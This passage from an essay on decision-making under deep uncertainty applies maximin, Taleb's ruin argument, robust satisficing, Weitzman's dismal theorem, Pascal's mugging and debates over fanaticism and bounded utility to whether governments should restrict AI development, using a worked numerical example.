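Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the forecasts, if right, establishes the first of Rawls's conditions, although they draw very different conclusions from it. Sunstein seems to agree with them about the numbers, since he doubts that anybody has a basis for saying whether the chance of horrific harm from AI in the next 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. But he also thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. Someone who accepts the range of 0.12% to 20% has only bounded uncertainty, and so has a weaker reason to use maximin.

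Nearly everyone would agree that human extinction is unacceptable, but people disagree about whether extinction by AI is realistic enough to meet Gardiner's extra requirement.

The sharpest disagreement is about the gains that precaution gives up. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls AI a "prime example" of a technology that calls for a maximin strategy. It argues that regulation that reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe is better than waiting until the costs and benefits can be measured. Sunstein supports strong protective measures against unknown risks of catastrophe, including those from AI, when waiting would be imprudent. But he warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. Bostrom's case for an early launch depends on such gains.

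Both descriptions can be accurate, because they apply to different policies. A few weeks of compulsory testing before each release would delay new medicines by a few weeks. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give up everything Bostrom hopes for. Gardiner's principle could therefore support the testing but not the ban, even if the danger from AI is the same.

The condition also makes the principle less useful. If a precaution sacrifices almost nothing, nearly everyone will support it without appealing to maximin, an objection Sunstein acknowledges. The principle matters most for measures such as Restrict at 2 units, which is a small loss compared with the catastrophe but not worthwhile on the sceptics' estimate. Strict maximin doesn't recommend Restrict in the example, so a defender has to rely on a looser idea of precaution that counts a lower chance of disaster as an improvement.

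Opponents of precaution also start from deep uncertainty. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that regulators can't prevent harms that nobody can foresee. She thinks some harm is inevitable while society learns about AI, and prefers rules for particular uses to general ones. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that interest groups on each side of the AI debate can appeal to their own principle. Howell's approach is sensible for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because people can correct the mistake and improve the rules, but it offers much less if the first serious mistake could leave nobody able to do so.

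### The argument from ruin

The best-known argument for treating such mistakes differently is in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and his co-authors. They accept cost-benefit analysis for harm that is local and recoverable. They call harm that is irreversible and spreads through a whole system "ruin", and their rule for it is to "avoid at all costs".

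Their reasoning depends on repetition. Someone who takes a 1% risk of death once will probably be fine. If she takes it 100 times, and the risks are independent, her chance of surviving is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Any constant risk, however small, eventually makes ruin almost certain if people keep taking it.

A high average can hide a large chance of ruin. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes all her money on a bet that has a 99% chance of increasing it by 5% and a 1% chance of losing it all. Each bet raises her expected wealth by about 4%, so after 100 bets the average result is about 48 times what she started with. But that average comes entirely from the 37% of cases in which she still has any money. In the other 63%, she has nothing.

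New generations of AI systems could pose a repeated risk of this kind. Imagine 30 generations that each carry a 0.3% risk of catastrophe, just below the action threshold of 0.4%. A government that treats each decision as if it were the only one will proceed every time, and the total risk will be about 8.6%. This would be a mistake if a single payment of 2 units could halve the risk from every generation, because making it would reduce the expected loss over the whole series from about 86 units to 46.

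However, repetition doesn't always favour caution. If the government lost the 2 units again with each generation it restricted, restricting throughout would have an expected loss of about 103 units, and proceeding would still be better. The risk may also fall as developers gain experience. If the first generation has a 1% risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is about 98%, no matter how many there are.

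Someone who minimises expected loss can accept this arithmetic and add up the whole series before choosing. The forecasts in the worked example already cover the whole period to 2100, so a government shouldn't multiply them again. She would reject only the instruction to avoid ruin whatever else must be given up. That instruction is also hard to carry out. The risks of pandemics and nuclear war recur every year without advanced AI, and if AI would help to prevent them, refusing to build it also means accepting a repeated risk of ruin.

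### Worst cases on both sides

The main objection to precaution, which also applies to maximin, is that precautions can end in disaster too, so a government that must avoid anything that could end in disaster has no options left. A country that restricts AI may lose cures that would have saved millions of people, or a less careful rival may build the dangerous system first. Sunstein points out that eliminating the worst case for every pandemic might mean keeping people at home indefinitely, and that strict rules against genetically modified food could deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition.

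Maximin avoids this paralysis, because some act always has the least bad worst outcome. But a remote possibility can reverse its recommendation. If there is any chance that a rival country will ignore the ban and cause the catastrophe anyway, the worst outcome of Ban rises from a loss of 45 units to 1,045. Maximin then recommends Proceed, whose worst outcome is a loss of 1,000. Without that chance, it would have recommended giving up as many as 999 units to prevent the catastrophe, but now it recommends giving up none.

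There may also be more than one catastrophe to worry about. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with other serious dangers, some of them 90% likely. Every danger is expensive to eliminate. If the society follows maximin, it may spend everything it has on the possible catastrophes and suffer the likely harms.

The natural defence is Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic, which would let the government ignore a rival's defiance if it were far-fetched. Lawfare's article similarly limits its argument to a "nontrivial" risk. But "realistic" and "nontrivial" describe how likely something is, so the view again depends on rough judgements of probability, which people disagree about for AI. If the government counted only outcomes with a probability of at least 1%, it would count the catastrophe on the concerned group's estimate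 of 20% but not on the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

A cut-off can also lead the government to restrict when the danger is small but proceed when it is larger. With the same 1% cut-off and only Proceed and Restrict to choose from, the government restricts if p is 1.5%, because halving the risk takes it below 1% and the catastrophe no longer counts. If p is 5%, the catastrophe counts under both acts and Proceed is better by 2 units, so the government proceeds.

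A defender could judge whether a disaster is realistic without using probabilities, by asking whether known science allows it. That test worked for the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. For AI, the test excludes very little, because no known law of nature rules out a reckless rival, an AI that kills everyone, or a permanent global dictatorship that begins as a safety measure. A government choosing between acts that could each lead to one of these outcomes needs at least a rough view of which is more likely.

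### Good enough in as many cases as possible

Robust satisficing is a milder kind of caution. Instead of considering only the worst case, it favours the act that gives acceptable results across the widest range of plausible scenarios. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough. The approach is popular among engineers and policy analysts who work on deep uncertainty, and *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad 2022) examines its philosophical basis.

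Robust Decision Making is a method that the research organisation RAND developed around 2000. Analysts build a computer model, run each policy through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and look for the conditions under which it fails. They then redesign the policy and test it again. In one early study, David Robalino and Robert Lempert compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 possible futures. The combination did better than the tax alone if there was at least a moderate chance both that climate damage would be high and that the economy would depart from textbook assumptions.

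Proceed and Restrict can be compared by hand. Suppose the government can accept an expected loss of up to 50 units. Proceed stays within that limit if p is at most 5%. Restrict stays within it if p is at most 9.6%, because 2 + 500 × 9.6% = 50. Restrict is acceptable over a wider range of p, so the rule selects it. The next table shows the results for other limits.

| Highest acceptable expected loss | Proceed is acceptable up to | Restrict is acceptable up to | Choice |
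|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.3% | 0.2% | Proceed |
| 4 units | 0.4% | 0.4% | Either |
| 50 units | 5% | 9.6% | Restrict |
| 150 units | 15% | Top of the range (20%) | Restrict |
| 200 units | Top of the range | Top of the range | Either |

The choice is the same for every limit between 4 and 200 units, which helps a government that isn't sure what it can accept. The choice is more sensitive to the cost of restricting. With a limit of 50 units, the two acts tie if Restrict costs 25 units, and Proceed is better if Restrict costs more.

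The rule also ignores how far a result is above or below the limit. Ban has an expected loss of 45 units whatever the probability, so it is acceptable throughout the range and ranks above Restrict under the rule. Yet Restrict has the lower expected loss whenever p is below 8.6%, and at 1% its expected loss is 7 units.

One of Mogensen and Thorstad's two challenges to robust satisficing is that it may depend on hidden probabilities. To say that an act is acceptable under "more" of the plausible probabilities, the government needs a way to measure how many there are. If it gives every part of the range equal weight, it seems to be treating each value of p as equally likely to be correct. Averaging them then gives about 10%, but supporters of the method wanted to avoid relying on a single probability.

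The result can depend on how different parts of the range are weighted. Analysts at RAND usually call a policy acceptable if its regret is small, meaning that it does almost as well as the best alternative. Suppose Restrict costs 25 units and the government can accept a regret of 5. Proceed is then acceptable when p is at most 6%, and Restrict when p is at least 4%. Measured in percentage points, Restrict is acceptable over 16 points of the range and Proceed over only about 6. But a government might think the step from 0.2% to 0.4% matters as much as the step from 5% to 10%. Measured in doublings, Proceed is acceptable over 5.6 and Restrict over 2.3.

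Mogensen and Thorstad suggest in reply that perhaps no probability in the range is correct, because the evidence supports only the range as a whole. The weights would then not be probabilities of anything. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure this will persuade people, partly because supporters of the method often describe probabilities as "unknown", which implies that a correct one exists. The reply also fails when analysts count possible futures instead of probabilities, since exactly one of those futures will happen.

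Their other challenge is to explain why the government should look for acceptable results instead of following the domain criterion, which picks the act that is best under the largest share of the probabilities. Mogensen and Thorstad compare each probability to a voter. Under the domain criterion, voters name only their favourite, so similar policies can split the vote. If 60% favour a climate policy that combines a tax with subsidies and 40% favour a tax alone, the combination wins. If the government then offers two versions of the combination, each may get 30%, which lets the tax win. Robust satisficing resembles approval voting, in which people can vote for every option they find acceptable, so both versions can keep the full 60%.

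This defence works only if the standard for an acceptable result is fixed, because adding another option can change a policy's regret. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed limit. They add that a planet too hot for life would be a catastrophe even if nothing could have prevented it, so how bad it is doesn't depend on the alternatives. In the table above, a fixed limit also removes the problem of weights, because whenever one act's acceptable range is larger, it includes all of the other's and so is larger however the government measures it. But Mogensen and Thorstad concede that other voting methods, which have no standard of acceptability, might be better.

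They also point out that nobody has had time to see whether the method leads to good results over decades. The method is also harder to apply to AI, because Robalino and Lempert could vary the assumptions in an economic model of energy use, but researchers have no comparable model of how people might lose control of AI. Running a bad model thousands of times would test a policy only against the futures that the model can produce.

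### The attempt to change US regulatory review

The most concrete proposal to use these methods in government concerns Circular A-4, the US Office of Management and Budget's (OMB) guidance to federal agencies on analysing the costs and benefits of new regulations. The 2003 version allows an agency that can't estimate probabilities to describe several plausible scenarios instead. It also suggests doing more research before making a rule, which could be valuable if the results arrive in time. Farber, writing for the Institute for Law & AI in 2022, complained that the circular doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with the results.

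Farber recommended that OMB tell agencies about Robust Decision Making and α-maxmin, which is the Hurwicz rule under another name, with α as the weight on the worst case. He imagines two models of the same decision, one with an expected harm of $1 billion and the other with $10 billion. An official who gives them equal weight, and has no further aversion to risk, would act as if the expected harm were $5.5 billion.

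Farber prefers this to maximin, which he calls a blunt tool when precaution is expensive. Officials would have to say which best and worst cases are plausible enough to consider and how pessimistic they want to be. He thinks politicians and the public could understand these questions, and that elected or appointed officials should answer them openly instead of leaving them to technical experts. For AI, the method would at least show who had chosen the plausible worst case, but it wouldn't remove the disagreement, because that choice raises the same difficulty as Gardiner's realistic threats.

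OMB published a draft revision of the circular in April 2023, with expanded guidance on several subjects, including uncertainty, as Hay and Xie (2023) report in *Circular A-4*. The final version followed in November and applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. An executive order published on 6 February 2025 directed OMB to revoke the new circular and restore the 2003 one (Federal Register, 2025), and OMB did so that month.

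The same order required agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations for repeal whenever they proposed a new one. It also required the total cost of new regulations in the 2025 fiscal year, after counting repeals, to be well below zero unless the law required otherwise. These limits apply to what rules cost, regardless of the harm they would prevent, so they make expensive precautions harder to adopt. Regulations concerning military or national security functions are exempt, which could matter for AI.

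The text that Farber criticised therefore applies to agencies again. An agency considering Restrict could present its results at 0.12%, 5% and 20% side by side, but the circular gives no method for choosing between them.

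## What unlimited losses do to expected-value reasoning

The worked example gives a catastrophe a fixed loss of 1,000 units. Some people would call the loss unlimited, which can mean several things. The loss may be finite but enormous, such as a billion units. The possible losses may each be finite, with no largest one. Or a single loss may be infinite, as an eternity of suffering would be.

### An enormous but finite loss

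Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of a billion units. Choosing Restrict still loses 2 units and halves the risk, so the action threshold falls from 0.4% to 2/(0.5 × 1,000,000,000), or 4 in a billion. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is 300,000 times that threshold. Even someone who put the risk at one in a million should restrict, so the choice no longer depends on which forecasters are right.

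The estimate still affects how much the government should spend. Halving the risk would be worth up to 600,000 units on the sceptics' estimate and 100 million on the concerned group's. If 1,000 units stand for everything people now alive could lose, no society could spend either amount. A government that took the billion-unit loss literally would have to give up nearly everything it had.

It would also have to fund almost any measure that might help. On the sceptics' estimate, a measure that costs 2 units is worth funding if it removes just one part in 600,000 of the risk. Nobody could detect a reduction that small or distinguish it from a slight increase.

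The larger figure can dominate the average even if a government thinks it is unlikely. If the government is 99% sure that the loss is 1,000 units and sees a 1% chance that it is a billion, the average is about 10 million units, and the threshold is 4 in 10 million.

### Finite losses with no largest value

A heavy tail can make the expected loss infinite even though every possible loss is finite. The standard example is the Pareto distribution, in which

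P(loss above x) = (m/x)^a

for any x above m. Here m is the smallest possible loss, and a measures how quickly larger losses become unlikely. If a is 2, doubling the loss cuts the probability to a quarter. If a is 1, doubling the loss halves the probability. If a is 0.5, doubling the loss cuts the probability by less than a third.

The expected loss is a × m/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite if a is 1 or less. Dividing the losses into bands, from m to 2m, 2m to 4m, and so on, shows why. When a is 2, each band adds half as much to the expected loss as the band before it, so the total is 2m. When a is 1, the losses in each band are twice as large and half as likely as those in the band before, so each of the infinitely many bands adds the same amount, about 0.69m, and the total has no limit. When a is 0.5, each band adds about 41% more than the last.

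An analyst can always get a finite answer by choosing a cap, K, and treating every larger loss as K. The expected loss is then m(1 + ln(K/m)) if a is 1, and 2√(mK) − m if a is 0.5. The next table assumes that a catastrophe causes a loss of at least 1,000 units.

| Cap on the loss | Expected loss if a = 2 | Expected loss if a = 1 | Expected loss if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,999 | 7,908 | 62,246 |
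| 1 billion | 2,000 | 14,816 | 1,999,000 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 | 21,723 | About 63 million |

When a is 2, the cap makes almost no difference to the expected loss. When a is 1, the expected loss keeps rising with the cap, but making the cap a million times higher doesn't quite triple it. When a is 0.5, the same increase multiplies the expected loss by about a thousand, and the most that the government should pay to halve the sceptics' 0.12% risk rises from 37 units to about 38,000. No evidence about AI supports one of these caps over another, so the answer depends mainly on an arbitrary choice of cap.

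An analyst can easily miss the problem in a simulation. When a is 0.5 and the cap is a billion, only one catastrophe in a thousand reaches the cap, but those cases make up half of the expected loss. An analyst who simulated 500 catastrophes would have a 61% chance of seeing none that reached the cap.

The St Petersburg game, known to mathematicians since the eighteenth century, has this property. A player has a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of winning $4, a 1/8 chance of winning $8, and so on without end. Each prize adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. For every prize x, the chance of winning at least x dollars is 2/x, so the tail has a equal to 1. Few people would pay even $100 to play, since the chance of winning more than that is only 1 in 64. Here too, a cap drastically lowers the expected winnings. They would be $21 if the casino could pay no more than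 about $1 million, and $31 if it could pay about $1 billion.

Extra money may be worth less to people the more they have, but the difficulty remains if the prizes are amounts of value instead. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes two separate games of this kind. Before anyone plays, tickets to the two games are equally good. Yet whatever prize a player wins in one game, she would swap it for an unused ticket to the other, because that ticket is worth more than any finite prize.

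A government would face a similar difficulty if Proceed had an infinite expected loss. Restrict halves that loss and adds 2 units, but both totals are still infinite, so comparing them gives no reason to choose either act. Comparing the acts under one cap at a time works better. In the table above, Restrict has the lower expected loss at every cap when a = 1 or a = 0.5, even on the sceptics' estimate.

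### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The tail exponents in the table are only illustrations. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that people should expect heavy tails for any danger they have little experience of. Using 22 climate studies and rough adjustments, he estimated that doubling greenhouse gases would have about a 5% chance of eventually warming the planet by more than 10°C, and about a 1% chance of warming it by more than 20°C. His argument depends on these figures being, as he called them, "wildly uncertain".

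His model compares the present with a future about two centuries away. Consumption, after subtracting climate damage, is 1 now and C in the future. Y is the natural logarithm of C, so a very negative Y means the economy has collapsed. People value an extra unit of consumption more when they have less. The value of that extra unit, called marginal utility, is C^(−η) in the model, or e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, people with a tenth of today's consumption value an extra unit 100 times as much as people do now.

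If Y follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a known spread, the probability of a collapse shrinks faster than marginal utility grows as the collapse gets more severe. Expected marginal utility is then finite, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis works.

In practice, analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, n. They can't rule out a true spread much larger than their best estimate, which would make an extreme collapse far more likely. Averaging over all the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution. The two are almost the same in the middle, but under the Student-t the probability of a very negative Y falls only about as fast as 1/|Y|^(n + k), where k represents what the analysts knew beforehand. Marginal utility grows exponentially with the size of the collapse, and an exponential eventually outgrows any power,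 so expected marginal utility is infinite. More data raises n but doesn't change this result, because n is always finite.

Ignoring the discount for time, expected marginal utility is how much consumption people would give up now for one more certain unit in the future. An infinite amount makes no sense, so Weitzman sets a floor on consumption, below which people die. The floor is lower the more people value survival, and it has the same effect as the cap K. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" is that expected marginal utility rises without limit as the value of survival rises.

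One of his examples shows how much the floor matters. He assumes that η is 2 and asks what share of their consumption people would give up to avoid a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. His formula gives about 33% if they value survival at 100 times their consumption, 83% at 1,000 times and 98% at 10,000 times. The figure of 100 is close to ordinary estimates of the value of a statistical life. Weitzman thinks the value of civilisation is presumably much higher, but doesn't claim to know how much.

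Narayanan and Kapoor would keep vague probabilities out of policy. Weitzman draws nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that, other things being equal, a vaguer probability of disaster deserves more attention. In his view, setting that probability to zero is also an arbitrary choice.

His list of other possible catastrophes includes pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems". He considered climate change the most worrying, partly because people know more about some of the other risks. Scientists know a lot about asteroid orbits, and natural selection has already tried countless genetic combinations without producing the disasters people fear from modified crops. Nobody has comparable knowledge of AI systems more capable than people, so by these criteria AI seems to belong with climate change.

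### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's replies

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but concluded that the theorem's conditions don't hold in many uncertain situations.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, uses a simpler model to show why. The probability density of a very low consumption level c is roughly c^k, and α measures aversion to risk, as η does in Weitzman's model. Expected utility is finite if k + 2 − α is above zero, so it is finite when k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but infinite when k is 1 and α is 3.5. A heavy tail alone therefore does not make expected utility infinite. Weitzman gets a stronger result because his heavy tail applies to the logarithm of consumption. The probability of falling below c then shrinks more slowly than any power of c, so even slight aversion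 to risk makes expected utility infinite.

Nordhaus also finds the utility function unrealistic. Suppose deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's function, society should pay even if the probability of an impact were 10^(−1,000,000), because the loss at zero consumption is infinite. Real societies accept a tiny chance of extinction when preventing it would ruin them.

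He then examines historical data on sharp falls in consumption and doesn't find a tail heavy enough for the theorem to apply. This is weaker evidence about extinction than about recessions and wars, since every disaster in the data left survivors to record it.

Weitzman (2009) accepts in his reply, *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, that nobody would pay an infinite amount. He says that limiting the loss or cutting off the tail removes the infinity, but that the answer then depends on where the limit or cutoff is set. He adds that Nordhaus uses the same kind of utility function in his own models. Weitzman (2011) repeats that he cares more about the basic ideas than about the mathematics he used to express them.

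Weitzman's example of a hidden assumption is the formula for damage from high temperatures. Economists usually assume that warming of T degrees leaves a share of consumption equal to 1/(1 + γT²), where γ sets the scale of the damage. Weitzman thinks e^(−γT²) is at least as reasonable. If both formulas give a 3% loss at 3°C, they are almost identical up to that point, but at 20°C the first leaves 42% of consumption and the second 26%. We can't tell from evidence of mild warming which is right, and small AI accidents may be just as poor a guide to very large ones.

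Nordhaus's more useful point for a government is that the theorem doesn't compare policies. If no measure could stop the very worst asteroids, they wouldn't affect the choice of policy, however terrible they were. Nordhaus suggests checking whether a decision stops changing as the analyst includes rarer events. Suppose planning for the worst earthquake in 100 years means keeping buildings 100 metres from a fault. If planning for the worst in 1,000 or 10,000 years hardly changes that distance, leaving out rarer events is harmless. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, no policy is best.

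When a is 0.5, the choice between Proceed and Restrict passes this test because Restrict stays better at every higher cap, but the choice of how much to spend does not, because the justified amount keeps growing as the cap rises. Weitzman asks economists to try many assumptions, rely on results that hold under all of them, and tell officials which results depend on the tail. By that standard, the case for a cheap measure such as Restrict can be solid even when nobody can defend a total budget.

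### Pascal's mugging

In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet, which contains $100, and promises to come back tomorrow with something worth $1 quadrillion. The man thinks there is only a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger will keep his promise, but that still gives the promise an expected value of $1,000. If the man follows expected value, he hands over his wallet. If he is less trusting, the stranger can promise more.

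The man could reply that bigger promises are harder to believe. If his probability falls faster than the promise grows, the expected value has a limit, and there may be no promise large enough to persuade him. This resembles a Pareto tail with *a* above 1. Weitzman's argument suggests that people with little evidence can't assume the probability falls that fast.

A forum *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher Petra Kosonen mentions the mugging as a danger for anyone who lets tiny probabilities of enormous value guide their actions. An agency could use the same trick on a government, justifying any budget by describing a large enough disaster. But the usual estimates of AI risk aren't that tiny, since the sceptics' 0.12% is more than a billion times the man's one in a trillion. The mugging is a fairer comparison for measures that are very unlikely to make any difference.

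### The case for and against fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a large enough outcome, however improbable, can outweigh any sure outcome. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) applies the definition to losses as well. For every bad outcome, a fanatic thinks a tiny chance of some much greater disaster is worse than that outcome for certain.

In *Summary*, Harris compares two charities. One distributes mosquito nets, and a donation of £1,500 will in all likelihood save a life. The other hopes to sustain valuable lives far into the future by simulating brains on computers, which is probably impossible. If the second charity has a one in 10^20 chance of creating 10^30 lives, its expected result is ten billion lives. Expected-value theory favours the speculative project in a case like this, as *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* explains,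 and most people find that absurd.

Beckstead and Thomas show that avoiding the conclusion is hard. In their story, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to trade it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, then one for 100 years with a chance 0.1% lower, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

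She can accept every trade, which is fanatical. She can refuse one of them, even though it would multiply her possible gain by ten for a tiny extra risk. Or she can say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last isn't better than the first, which denies that "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C).

Refusing a trade is the natural choice, and people usually defend it by limiting value or ignoring very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas argue that refusing leads to worse problems. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it will save only 999. This is clearly better. If she makes the same kind of offer 1,000 times, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people, and otherwise saves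 nobody. Someone who rejects fanaticism may have to say that this machine is no better than the original, even though every step improved it.

Limits on value also make choices depend on events that nobody can affect. If there is a limit to how bad things can be, a new catastrophe matters less in a universe that has already contained terrible suffering, because that universe is closer to the limit. A government would then need to know about life in distant galaxies to decide what to do about AI. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) raises the same problem with events in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson also argues that people who reject fanaticism must either rank pairs of options with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability determine their choices.

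A limit on how bad losses can be also encourages extreme risk-taking. Suppose a coin toss decides the outcome of two acts. The first leads to 10 billion years of misery on heads and an hour of happiness on tails. The second leads to 10^80 years of misery on heads and an hour and one second of happiness on tails. If 10 billion years of misery is already close to the limit, the extra misery hardly counts, and the extra second of happiness can make the second act better. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible.

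Fanaticism also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas prove that a fanatic can always construct a game like the St Petersburg game by making the prize at each step large enough. If she also accepts that one option is at least as good as another whenever it turns out at least as well in every case, she must rank the game above every prize she could win. Their proof doesn't assume expected-value theory, so giving up that theory doesn't solve the problem.

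People who reject fanaticism may still have to act like fanatics if they aren't certain they are right to reject it. Suppose someone treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty and takes a weighted average of the theories she finds plausible. If even one of those theories puts no limit on value, the average has no limit either, however little weight she gives that theory. The government that gave a 1% chance to a loss of a billion units had a finite version of this problem. Beckstead and Thomas note that she could instead follow only the theory she finds most likely, but she would then give the others no weight.

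These arguments make it unreasonable to reject a calculation merely because it gives great weight to an unlikely disaster, but they don't make the calculation reliable. The woman with the ticket knows all her probabilities exactly, whereas a government has to guess both the risk and how much a policy would reduce it. A government can also restrict AI at a risk of 0.12% without being fanatical, since fanaticism is a claim about every probability above zero.

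### An infinite loss

If a catastrophe were infinitely bad, the action threshold would be zero. Any reduction in its probability would justify any finite cost, so Restrict would be better than Proceed whether it cost 2 units or 2 trillion. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics can hardly avoid reasoning the same way about infinite gains, because if some finite reward is large enough to make a tiny chance worth taking, an infinite reward must be large enough too.

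They describe a future society that has reached the limits of technology and is almost certain that infinite value is impossible. It can build an excellent but finite utopia or search for a way to achieve infinite value. A society obsessed with infinity would spend nearly everything on the search, and would continue until it was completely certain of failure.

In practice, infinite stakes bring back the problem that Mogensen raised about charities, because for most acts nobody can tell whether they make an infinite outcome slightly more or less likely. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a partial solution. Helping future people to survive and flourish is probably best even if only finite value counts, and a flourishing civilisation would also be well placed to achieve infinite value if that is possible. Counting infinite value would then usually not change which acts are best, but it could make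 the reasons for them strange. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking might be to live long enough for someone to discover a way to live forever.

### When restricting carries the same danger

So far, larger losses have favoured Restrict because only Proceed could make the catastrophe more likely. But a restriction can end in disaster too, as critics of precaution point out. Suppose Restrict adds a probability q of the same loss, L. Its expected loss is then 2 + (0.5p + q) × L, compared with p × L for Proceed. Restrict is better when

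(0.5p − q) × L > 2

As L grows, the 2 units become irrelevant, and the choice depends on whether q is smaller than half of p. The next table uses a loss of a billion units.

| p | q | Expected loss of Proceed | Expected loss of Restrict | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.01% | 1.2 million | 0.7 million | Restrict |
| 0.12% | 1% | 1.2 million | 10.6 million | Proceed |
| 20% | 1% | 200 million | 110 million | Restrict |
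| 20% | 12% | 200 million | 220 million | Proceed |

If q is 1%, the action threshold is 2.4% when a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000 units and just above 2% when it means a loss of a billion. Without q, the same change lowered the threshold from 0.4% to 4 in a billion. The disagreement between the sceptics and the concerned group therefore matters again, and the larger loss makes it far worse to act or hold back wrongly.

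People know least about these quantities. The forecasts in the worked example cover only p, not q or the share of the original risk that Restrict removes. If that share were only a tenth, q would have to be below a tenth of p.

The disasters on each side may also differ in size. Weitzman asks how the heavy tail of climate damage compares with the tails of proposed remedies, such as nuclear power and geoengineering. He wants much more research on spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet in an emergency, but warns that the side effects are largely unknown.

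Suppose p is 10% and the catastrophe has a Pareto tail with a = 1. Restrict halves that risk but adds a 0.1% chance of another disaster, perhaps a permanent global dictatorship, whose tail is heavier (a = 0.5). Both disasters cause losses of at least 1,000 units.

| Cap on the loss | Expected loss that Restrict prevents | Expected loss that Restrict adds, besides its cost of 2 | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
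| 1 million | 395 | 62 | Restrict |
| 1 billion | 741 | 1,999 | Proceed |
| 1 trillion | 1,086 | 63,245 | Proceed |

Which act is better depends on the cap, even though the disaster Restrict adds is 50 times less likely than the part of the original risk it removes. If the tails were swapped, a higher cap would favour Restrict. Beckstead and Thomas's suggestion to promote survival and flourishing doesn't help much here either, because supporters of both acts can sincerely claim to be doing that.

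## Ways to keep unlimited losses from deciding everything

When a loss has no limit, an arbitrary cap or a very remote possibility can determine what a government should do. To prevent this, philosophers and economists have proposed limiting the badness assigned to any outcome, ignoring very small probabilities, using a weaker test than expected loss, or valuing a catastrophe by what living people would pay to avoid it. Most people would want a rule to take a 5% risk of extinction seriously without letting a one-in-a-billion risk consume the budget, so these two risks are useful for checking each proposal.

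### A limit on how bad an outcome can be

Under bounded utility, every additional death makes an outcome worse, but total badness never passes a fixed limit. The government then minimises expected loss as before.

The best argument for a limit comes from the theorems that justify expected-value reasoning. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, points out that the standard axioms behind them require utility to be bounded, because of an axiom called continuity. Suppose losing nothing is better than losing $100, which is better than playing some terrible gamble. Continuity requires that a small enough chance of having to play the gamble, with no loss otherwise, is better than losing $100 for certain. But if losses had no limit, the gamble could be a St Petersburg game with an infinite expected loss. Any chance of playing it would also have an infinite expected loss, so no chance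 would be small enough. Someone who relies on these theorems therefore can't also appeal to unlimited losses, unless she restricts the axioms to gambles with finitely many outcomes.

The theorems don't establish where the limit is. If it is 1,000 units, the loss assumed in the worked example, the action threshold for Restrict is still 0.4%, so a 5% risk justifies the measure. A one-in-a-billion risk would justify it only if the limit were above 4 billion units. A limit keeps the answer finite, but it can still justify enormous sacrifices. If the limit were a million units, perhaps to allow for future generations, the threshold would be 4 in a million. Halving the sceptics' 0.12% risk would then be worth up to 600 units, more than half of everything that people now alive could lose.

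The main drawback is that further deaths hardly count once the loss is close to the limit. Suppose the limit is 1,000 units and each additional billion deaths adds half as much as the billion before. The first billion deaths add 500 units and the eighth billion add about 4. Under this rule, the government should prefer a 50% chance that all eight billion people die, an expected loss of 498 units, to the certain death of one billion people chosen at random, a loss of 500. Yet everyone's own chance of dying would be 50% instead of 12.5%. Kosonen shows more generally that, if welfare adds up across people, following a bounded theory sometimes means choosing a prospect that is better for nobody and worse for some.

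A defender of a limit on badness can set it so high that eight billion deaths fall far below it. The same problem then arises for larger losses, such as the loss of many future generations. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that badness has a limit, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of suffering.

They also show that a limit on total value can favor long shots. In their example, the people of a utopia are almost certain that their history was happy but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the past was happy, the world's total value is already close to the limit, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy was real, can therefore rank above one that helps everyone if the past was happy.

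### Ignoring very small probabilities

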